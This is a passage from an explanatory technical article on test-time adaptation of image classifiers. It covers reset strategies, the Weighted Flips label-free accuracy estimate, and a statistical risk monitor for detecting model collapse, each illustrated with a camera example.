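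RDumb still relies on selection, because between resets it uses EATA's entropy and similarity filters, though not EATA's penalty on weight changes. Press and colleagues reported in 2023 that every method they tested eventually lost accuracy on long streams except EATA, which has that penalty. Since RDumb resets to avoid collapse, the filters alone were evidently not considered enough for a long stream. A penalty or a reset is also needed to keep the weights near their starting point, and the CIFAR-100-C failures described earlier show that the penalty does not always succeed.

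Resetting without a filter can also rescue a method, as the dropout-triggered resets did for Tent. But those resets lowered the accuracy of methods that were already stable, because a reset discards useful learning along with the errors. Resetting at a fixed interval has the same drawback. Press and colleagues found that the number of steps before accuracy peaks varies with the data, so 1,000 steps may be too many for thick fog and too few for light rain. Choosing the right interval from the stream requires some estimate of accuracy.

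### Noticing failure without labels

Press and colleagues built such an estimate from their clustering account. If a model's features are already well clustered, adaptation should change few of its answers. Their method, Weighted Flips, classifies 1,000 images with the original model, adapts for 1,000 steps, and adds up the confidence percentiles of the images whose predicted class has changed. A formula fitted beforehand on labelled data converts the sum x into an accuracy:

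accuracy = 0.00036x² − 0.32x + 75.66.

If 200 images change class and their average percentile is 0.3, then x is 60 and the estimate is about 58%. Over 23 ImageNet-scale datasets, the average error was 5.75 points, compared with 8.17 for the best existing method. On CIFAR-10 it was 16.64 points, because almost no predictions changed class. The estimate describes how hard the new conditions are for the original model, and doesn't directly show that the adapted model has started to fail.

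*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends a statistical test that tracks a model's average error from the start of the stream. The test computes a lower bound on that average and an upper bound on the model's error on familiar labelled data. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. Both bounds hold at all times simultaneously, so an operator can check after every batch without increasing the chance of a false alarm.

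That test needs labels for the stream, so Schirmer and colleagues replace the errors with uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the confidence. The monitor flags every input whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. For errors that are simply right or wrong, the following always holds:

error rate = share flagged − share flagged but right + share not flagged but wrong.

Only the first term on the right can be measured on an unlabelled stream. The method assumes that the share of the stream flagged but right is no larger than the sum of two shares: the share flagged but right on familiar data, and the share of the stream that is wrong but not flagged. The error rate on the stream is then at least the share flagged there minus the share flagged but right on familiar data. Suppose the camera's model gets 24% of stored clear photographs wrong and flags another 8% that it gets right. If it flags 45% of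 the pictures on the road, its error rate there is at least 37%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the limit is 29%, so the alarm sounds. The actual test also allows for sampling error on both sides of this comparison.

Adaptation makes models more confident, so a fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer inputs. Schirmer and colleagues therefore choose a new threshold for each adapted model, using the value that best separates right from wrong predictions on the labelled familiar data. This only requires uncertainty to rank errors above correct answers, which is a weaker condition than good calibration. But the camera would have to store some labelled photographs and regularly run them through the model.

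Schirmer and colleagues report that the monitor detected harmful changes and raised no false alarms across a range of methods, datasets and shifts, but its guarantee covers only false alarms. If the model confidently calls foggy bridges geysers while still classifying clear photographs well, the thresholds look fine and the lower bound, though still true, is too low to trigger an alarm. The monitor can therefore miss confident errors, as the confidence filters can. A collapse that also ruins the answers on the stored photographs should be much easier to catch.

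The test also reacts slowly to late failures, because it averages the error from the beginning. In the camera example, suppose the error stays at 24% for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 99%. Even if the errors were known exactly, the average would take about 72 more batches to pass the 29% limit, or about 715 if the jump came after 10,000 good batches. An operator could restart the monitor at intervals, but each restart would add a new chance of a false alarm. The guarantee also assumes independent inputs, and successive pictures from one camera are far from independent, so it would be safer to feed the monitor pictures taken some minutes apart.
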